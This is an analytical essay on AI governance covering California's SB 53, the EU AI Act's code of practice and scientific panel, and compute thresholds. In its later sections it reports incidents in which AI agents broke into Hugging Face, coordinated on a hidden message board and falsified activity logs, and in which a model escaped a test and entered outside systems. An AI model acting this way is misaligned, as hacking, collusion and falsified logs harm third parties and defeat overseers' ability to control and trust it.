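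Training compute is the nearest equivalent to CFCs in AI, since regulators can count chips and require cloud companies to report large training runs. Satellite images and electricity data might expose a hidden data centre, but they would reveal much less about its activity than an air sample reveals about CFCs. Compute is also a poorer guide to harm. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, while the danger from a training run depends on the algorithms, data and safeguards.

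Governments acted on ozone before anyone had measured the predicted damage, and people who want to regulate AI before it causes a disaster can fairly cite that precedent. But the ozone prediction came from chemistry that researchers could test in a laboratory, and they had already found CFCs in the stratosphere in the expected amounts. Forecasts that people will lose control of AI have no comparable theory behind them. The ozone case therefore supports acting on a well-tested prediction more strongly than it supports acting on one that experts cannot yet quantify.

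The most obvious mismatch between the ozone treaty and AI is speed. A new ozone limit requires six months' notice before a meeting and usually takes effect six months after the decision, so the evidence behind it is normally about a year old when it begins to apply. At the latest rate, the length of software task that AI agents can complete grows about tenfold in a year. Assessments every four years would be useless for rules that depend on such figures. An AI treaty could use a shorter cycle, as the ozone parties did when they tightened their limits in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997. Scholefield and colleagues cite a draft treaty under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold, and California already requires a yearly review of the definitions in its law.

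The 1987 text also guarded against slow decisions or deadlock by making the stricter limit the default. The 50% cut would take effect in 1998 unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the assessments. A legislature could do the same with AI by scheduling a testing requirement to extend to smaller training runs on a fixed date unless officials decided against it after an assessment. Critics who fear premature rules would dislike that default, but they would know the deadline for making their case.

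## How a commissioned report became law in California

California is the clearest case so far of a government asking scientists for advice on AI and then passing a law that drew on it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and exactly a year later signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. In between, academics convened by Newsom reported on how to govern frontier models. SB 53 follows their advice fairly closely on what developers should disclose, but does much less to check whether the disclosures are true.

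### The veto and the commission

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training one of the largest models, be able to shut it down, and hire outside auditors, according to a September analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have updated the definition of a covered model. A developer whose model caused deaths or serious damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

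Besides asking for better evidence, Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill ignored how people used a model and would have held large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks.

That September he asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer led the writing. The group released a draft on 18 March 2025, and the final version names 24 reviewers, none of whom listed an AI developer as an employer. They included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed the professors' letter in favour of the bill Li had opposed.

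The group also collected comments through a feedback form. A chapter of the final report sorts them into requests for clarification, criticism of the substance and questions for later research, and describes the changes. At least one addition made the report more worrying. It states that evidence had grown "even since the release of the draft" that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that concerns about loss of control were also better supported. This addition may owe more to new results that spring than to the comments. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the passage.

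The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. But they went further than the international AI reports by offering eight policy principles, several of which legislators could turn into clauses.

Bommasani and colleagues did not really produce the analysis that Newsom had said was missing. They explained that AI has no rigorous science of evaluation yet, so they counted historical cases, modelling and simulations as evidence alongside experiments. One case was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. AI developers also know more about their products than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the state should require developers to publish what they know and have it checked independently,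 an approach they called "trust but verify". Newsom had given the lack of evidence as his reason for a veto, and their conclusion made it a reason to pass a law that would produce evidence.

### What the law kept and what it lost

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

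The bill was stronger before its final amendments, which legislators published on 5 September 2025, about a week before the final vote.

| Subject | Report's recommendation | Bill before September 2025 | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers publish their safety practices, tests and risks | Public safety protocol, public results for each new model, public assessments of risks from internal use | Public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model; summaries on internal use go to the state in confidence |
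| Third-party assessment | Independent experts verify developers' claims | Yearly audits from 2030 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors; no audits |
| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering reports of danger as well as of lawbreaking | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Adverse event reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may also report |
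| Adaptable thresholds | Officials can change both the numbers and what they measure | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue; the Attorney General can redefine who is covered | 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue; the Department of Technology recommends changes each year |
| Maximum penalty | Not among the principles | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

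According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), the journalist Jason Winshell attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But not all the amendments favoured industry. The July version of the bill had defined a catastrophe as one causing more than 100 casualties, and halving that number made the law slightly broader.

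Dropping the audit requirement weakened the report's approach more than any other change. Bommasani and colleagues had written that transparency was insufficient without independent verification. SB 53 requires large developers to explain their approach to using third parties, but it sets no minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company could publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing, because the law sets no standard for frameworks. The company can also weaken its promises later, provided that it gives its reasons within 30 days.

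A large developer must still comply with its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it, and the Attorney General can sue if it breaks either rule. He will depend mostly on journalists and whistleblowers to learn of violations. The final amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so SB 53 does not protect an outside tester who finds a problem. It does not protect most of a company's own engineers either, because it covers only employees whose job includes managing these risks. The maximum penalty for each violation is also small for these firms, at no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

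The July version of the bill delayed audits until 2030 to give an auditing profession time to develop. Removing the audit requirement has had no practical effect so far, and the legislature has three years to restore it on the original schedule. Removing the Attorney General's power to redefine who the law covers had an effect much sooner.

### How far the report caused the law

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the academics had released even a draft. At first it contained two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he announced that he was expanding it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations for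 the new provisions. A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" the recommendations, and it proposed further amendments, including the audits, to bring the text closer to the report.

That timing is good evidence of the report's influence. Wiener's account is weaker evidence, because he needed Governor Newsom, who had commissioned the report, to sign the bill. Presenting the bill as the advice of Newsom's own experts made a second veto harder to justify.

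The bill's opponents relied on the report too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that SB 53 departed from it by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. They had a point, since Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, noting that small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The associations also argued for less reporting, citing a passage on disclosing vulnerabilities carefully. By September 2025, the two sides were arguing far more about whether the bill matched the report than about whether the state should act at all.

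New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives a rough idea of what California might have done without the report. The New York legislature passed it in June 2025, the month the Californian group finished its work. The bill also required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 1047 had included versions of most of these in 2024, along with the 10^26 threshold, so California would probably have adopted them anyway if it had passed any law on frontier models. The Assembly committee identified two features of SB 53 that the report recommended and the New York bill lacked: a public transparency report for each deployed model, and a channel inside each company for employees to raise concerns.

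The report may also have influenced a smaller provision of SB 53 that excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

SB 53 is even more exposed than SB 1047 to Newsom's objection that smaller models might prove as dangerous as larger ones, because it uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. He probably signed it because it required far less of developers, rather than because of the report. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, he said it "does a little, not enough". The report gave Newsom a respectable basis for signing a disclosure law and gave Wiener a design for one, but bargaining with industry largely determined how strict the law was.

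### The first year

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The complaint was possible because SB 53 made companies' published commitments legally binding. But without an auditor, outsiders could judge compliance only from the company's own documents.

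The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer was a much harder test of the law. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

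The definition of a critical safety incident makes this easy to understand. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
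- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did deceive OpenAI, but during an internal test, and the state would also have had to show that they had raised the risk of a catastrophe. The July 2025 version of the bill was broader and included any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which might well have covered the hacking of a company's servers. Legislators later deleted that phrase, and seem to have lost a report on the most important AI incident of 2026 as a result.

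The hack also revived the argument over SB 1047. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the hack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that under the bill California would by now be setting up mandatory audits. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

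Wiener may be right, but SB 1047 also had a training threshold of 10^26 operations. If the models involved took less than that to train, the bill would have missed them too, unless the new state board had already changed the definition. Calvin's argument about audits is stronger. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the groups also agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

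Then, in August, OpenAI called on legislators to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed SB 53, but OpenAI is not on the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, raised a more basic problem at the August hearing, telling officials it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first official figures should help a little. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers will not be able to tell which developers reported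 anything. If the definition excluded an event as serious as the Hugging Face hack, a low incident count will also be weak evidence that the models are safe.

State Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the hack. On 18 November 2026 Newsom's office announced next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads two of them closely and concludes that Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The other, SB 27, would go far beyond anything in the 2025 report by limiting how much computing power companies can use for AI research and possibly how fast capabilities can grow.

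Members of the original group have tried to help the state apply the law. Singer was lead writer of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published in November, and Cuéllar was a co-author. The guide calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The list of contributors also shows how small this field is. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, and another co-author has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The move to the state office gives California some of the expertise it lacks, but the moves to AI companies will give critics a reason to doubt the group's future advice.

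### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a conservative think tank. The paper says SB 53 inspired both laws, but New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

California influenced New York's RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. The passed version required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead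 of California's 15 days, and set up an oversight office in its financial regulator. The act's main requirements take effect in January 2027.

A weak law in one state can limit what the next state demands, because companies prefer to follow one set of rules and can most easily defend the least demanding version that a large state has already accepted. But three states that require similar documents will be able to compare them, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks.

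The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating frontier AI. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws until the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. More recently, members of both parties have circulated but not formally introduced a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

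SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law as an alternative way to comply with the incident-reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least as strict. Pre-emption without an equivalent federal duty would cut off the supply of evidence just as the first yearly summaries were due. The main argument for SB 53 was that it would produce evidence for later laws, including federal ones.

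Americans for Responsible Innovation warns against copying SB 53 into federal law as it stands. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily correct a definition, while Congress might take years. A federal version would need an agency that could update the definitions itself, set minimum standards and act in an emergency.

### The 10^26 threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that SB 53 probably does not apply to most of the models it released that year. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), says that most of these models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anthropic's figures do too, according to a clarification from its co-founder Sam McCandlish,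 relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Anthropic may still legally be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter on the same post guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed it. But a developer has to publish risk assessments and report incidents only for models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes long safety documents for its other models anyway, though SB 53 does not require them.

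The law's limited coverage is partly a result of the amendments of September 2025. Under the July version, if a developer had one model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the bill covered all of its general-purpose models, although the developer could exclude some by explaining why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The final version covers only the models that cross the threshold themselves, and "encourages" developers to report incidents involving their other models.

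The threshold seems to cover some of Anthropic's rivals. Our World in Data, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest of any model. The next six models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Brookings states in an explainer that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures. Epoch has no estimate for about half of the notable models in its database, and many of those are the newest leading models.

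Such disagreement weakens one of the main arguments for using compute, which is that officials can measure it. They need the developer to tell them the figure, and companies usually keep it secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic says that outsiders had been overestimating its compute. SB 53 does not require a developer just below the threshold to prove that it is below.

Better algorithms have let at least one leading company advance the frontier without crossing the compute threshold. Legislators could reasonably have expected a fixed threshold to cover more models every year, and perhaps too many, because the compute that developers use to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

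McCandlish concludes that a 10^26 threshold can miss highly capable models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said reliance on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The state's explanation in August seems to have been about the kind of harm, and both explanations may be correct. If so, legislators would have to lower the threshold and restore some of the deleted wording to make a similar incident reportable.

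Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, which the EU already uses. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although the requirements burden a company less if it already publishes most of the required documents.

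A lower compute threshold would help for a while, but further gains in efficiency would make it less effective in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues foresaw this in 2025, when they advised legislators to make sure that officials could replace the measure itself as well as the number. McCandlish likewise wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists, so a developer might begin training without knowing whether the law will apply. The July bill told the Attorney General to consider whether developers could know this in advance, how simple a definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it, which has turned out to be difficult for compute.

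The simplest fix may be to return to the July rule and cover all the general-purpose models of any developer that has crossed the threshold once. Officials would then need to establish only whether each company had crossed the threshold, rather than check every model. The rule would not cover a small firm with a dangerous model, which was Newsom's worry in 2024, or a large firm that had never needed 10^26 operations to train a model. But if Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, the rule would cover most of the company's models that the current definition has missed.

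The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider federal and international standards and consult academics, companies, open-source developers and other agencies. It may propose criteria based on capabilities. The department can only recommend changes, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adopt a new definition by the same date.

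One reasonable argument for leaving the decision to the legislature is that the definition determines who bears the law's duties, and companies could not have predicted what an official would choose. But legislation can be slow, and an ordinary bill passed in September 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, two years after the law began to apply. An urgency bill would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

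## How independent experts write and help enforce the EU's rules

The European Union has given outside experts a larger formal role than California did. Its AI Act of 2024 left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, and independent experts led the drafting. A panel of 60 scientists now advises the regulator (the European Commission's AI Office) and can send it formal warnings. The Commission still decides whether to act on what the experts say. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents in its first case.

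### How broad duties became specific measures

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a policy on copyright, among other things. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, but does not say how many tests are enough or how soon a company must report an accident. Legislators expected the technology to change faster than they could amend a statute, so they told the AI Office to organise a code of practice.

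Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. The AI Office had picked 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risks, and companies' internal governance. Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change.

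Several of the Code's chairs and vice-chairs were also writing scientific assessments. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures, and one of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, was lead writer of the first full International AI Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for transparency while he led the writing of California's report. The Safety Report came out in January 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code. Its findings could reach the EU's rules through people who worked on both, without a summit or government endorsing them first. This route is quick, but outsiders cannot easily trace which finding led to which measure.

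The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and gives more detail on the duties in Article 55.

| Duty in the Act | What the Code asks of companies that sign |
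|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test it with methods suited to each risk, and normally let independent outsiders test it too |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Adopt a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
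| Keep the model secure | State which attackers the company intends to withstand, including insiders, and protect the model accordingly |

For example, the chairs had to add a lot of detail to the duty to assess and reduce risks. A company first identifies the risks its model might pose. It must always consider four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with risk tiers it defined beforehand, usually based on what the model can do, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must either add safeguards and assess the model again or hold it back.

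The company chooses its own tiers, which is the least strict part of the procedure. No scientific body has established how much help with a biological weapon is too much, so the chairs had no established limit to adopt. But the AI Office receives the framework and can challenge limits that look too lenient.

### What changed between the drafts

The longest argument was about which risks companies must assess. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a separate list of risks that companies could choose to consider. In March 2025, several politicians who had negotiated the Act, including the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, complained to the Commission that this made a legal requirement optional. Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the Code to cover threats to reliable news, left the talks.

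The final text is a compromise. It does not return discrimination to the compulsory list, but it also requires companies to search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights beside the four compulsory risks, as if they had equal standing. In practice, a company can search for such a threat, decide that its model does not pose one, and take no further steps.

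Outside testing was the other main dispute. Safety researchers wanted it to be compulsory, because a company that tests its own model has an obvious reason to be lenient. Developers objected that the Act lets them choose between internal and independent tests, and its preamble does mention both. The final Code requires outside tests but allows two exceptions. A company can skip them if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified testers and found none. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work. Still, the Code is stricter than California's SB 53, which sets no minimum for outside assessment.

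The EU's disclosure arrangements are nearly the reverse of California's. Companies give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but publish summaries only if the public needs them to assess or reduce a systemic risk. European officials may therefore learn much more than Californian ones, while researchers and journalists learn less.

Publishers and developers fought hardest over the copyright chapter, a dispute that scientific evidence could do little to settle. Rights holders called the resulting chapter far too weak. The chairs explained the other changes in general terms and did not credit particular groups. The wording on fundamental rights improved after politicians complained, but the chairs had heard the same objection from many participants.

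### Who signed and who complained

The Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this some other way. By 1 August 2025, when the Commission and the member states endorsed the Code, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

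Some signatories also had objections. Google warned that the rules could slow Europe's development of AI. Mistral had joined more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The American mission to the EU had also written to the Commission in April to oppose the draft. These objections were mainly about the burden on companies, rather than the chairs' judgment of the evidence.

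Civil society groups complained more about the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, reported in April 2025 that the large developers had private workshops with the chairs. The two groups said most other participants were limited to crowded online meetings, where they could vote for one another's questions but rarely got to discuss the text.

It was reasonable to meet the developers separately, because they would have to carry out the measures and knew things about their models that nobody else in the process did. A chair who never spoke to them might have demanded a test that does not work. But the AI Office could have published a full record of each workshop and offered similar ones to independent testers and human rights groups. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the chairs' expertise gave the Code credibility, but the unequal access damaged its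 legitimacy among the groups with the fewest staff to send.

### The 10^25 threshold

The Act uses compute, at least initially, to determine which developers face the strictest duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. When negotiators settled on the figure in December 2023, outside estimates put only a couple of models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, above it. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

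Unlike California's threshold, the EU's only creates a presumption that a model above it carries systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, its test results and how many people use it. For example, if a company trained a dangerous model very efficiently, using 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still apply the strict rules to it.

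The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can object. The EU is probably less likely than California to miss efficiently trained models such as Anthropic's, partly because its threshold is a tenth of California's and partly because officials can apply the rules to models below it.

Someone still has to identify the efficient model, though, and European officials still rely on developers for compute figures. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), notes that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

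### The members of the Scientific Panel

One of the Scientific Panel's jobs is to notice such models. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, two months before gaining the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced 60 members, the most that the rules allow. Under Article 68 of the Act, they warn the AI Office about systemic risks, advise it on which models carry those risks, help it develop ways of testing models, and assist national authorities.

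The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out who can serve on the panel. During their two-year term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce who sit on the UN's panel could not have joined this one. Members must also declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including those of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat must publish the declarations.

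The ban applies only to a member's current ties. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, a laboratory that has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The regulation is unclear about how the ban applies when the contract is with a member's employer. Excluding all such people would leave the panel without much of the practical experience it needs. Publishing the declarations is a reasonable substitute, because readers can check a member's ties before deciding how much weight to give an opinion.

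Nationality matters more on this panel than on most scientific committees. At least four fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries gets at least one member if it has a suitable applicant, and can have at most three. According to the European Commission's list, 49 members come from these countries, one more than the minimum, and every EU country has at least one. The other 11 include Bengio, two Americans and a Chinese researcher.

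These quotas presumably deprive the panel of some expertise, since AI safety researchers are not spread evenly across Europe. But no government can say that the panel shut out its scientists. That will be useful if the AI Office ever orders a popular model off the market and has to defend the decision in 27 countries.

The panel is much less independent of the regulator than of companies. The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and has to agree to them. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation, and chooses who works on each task. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI governance, as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

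This closeness does little harm to ordinary advice and probably makes it more relevant. It is a bigger problem when the panel thinks the AI Office has overlooked a danger. Members can start work on a warning without asking anyone, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An expert with a university job would have to investigate a model, draft the warning and win over colleagues, all unpaid.

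### What the panel can make the AI Office do

The panel has two formal ways to press for action. It can send a qualified alert about a particular model, and it can ask for information that a company has not made public.

| | Qualified alert | Request for company information |
|---|---|---|
| Members who must agree | A majority, or 31 of 60 | One third, or 20 of 60 |
| Deadline for the AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
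| If the AI Office declines | It closes the alert | It must give the panel its reasons |
| If the AI Office agrees | It informs the member states' AI Board and starts one or more measures | It can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company |

Article 90 allows the panel to issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or should count as a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers to demand documents, test the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the Office goes ahead, three panel members advise on the measures.

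The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert. It can also delay the start of the two-week period by asking for more information, because the period begins only when the alert is complete. And it can close an alert without explaining why, although it must give reasons when it rejects a request for information. This seems backwards, since an alert has the backing of more experts and concerns a more serious matter. The Commission could amend its regulation to require a written answer, as Britain's climate law does.

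Requests for company documents need fewer votes, but other conditions restrict them. Only a rapporteur, the member whom the AI Office's side has appointed to lead a task, can submit one. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office weighs the request against the need to protect the company's trade secrets. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can read them, for a limited time, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality.

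To persuade 31 panel members to support an alert, its sponsors may need evidence from inside a company. But most of those members would not be allowed to see that evidence and would have to rely on what three colleagues told them.

The secretariat must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the conclusions of hearings, and the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential material. Alerts are not on that list. A court might count an alert as an opinion, but the AI Office could argue that the alert is part of an investigation.

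There is no public record of a qualified alert so far, and the Commission did not mention one when it described the panel's work in late November 2026. The panel has therefore probably not sent any, though the rules on publication are weak enough that it could have done so without outsiders hearing of it.

### The first case

Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission's powers to investigate and fine companies took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic had then reported that one of its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into the systems of three organisations.

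The AI Office did not wait for its scientists before demanding information from companies. In August it sent its first formal demands, on security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Requests went to more than 30 companies in all. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

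OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A formal request has more force because the Commission can fine a company that gives false or misleading answers.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models that had escaped control. They also discussed whether people can still monitor the newest models, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. The experts told her that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, that many incidents might be going unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended. Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows incidents involving AI agents, relayed this account from Euronews in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

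After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every containment breach by a model, whether it affected the EU, and how they had since changed their safety and security practices. Uuk's newsletter adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

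Two of these questions closely match what the panel had discussed. If experts fear that many incidents go unreported, it makes sense to ask for a complete list rather than more detail about the two well-known ones. The question about monitoring also follows from the agenda of 9 October. The AI Office might have thought of both questions itself, but the Commission credits the panel with contributing. Few assessments in AI have such a short and well-documented path from an expert's concern to a demand that a company has to answer.

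The panel did all this without using either of its formal powers. An alert on 9 October would have required the AI Office to decide within about two weeks whether to act, but the Office was already acting and could have met the obligation by pointing to its own requests. Informal advice was quicker and did not need 31 votes. The formal powers will matter more if the panel ever wants an investigation that the AI Office opposes.

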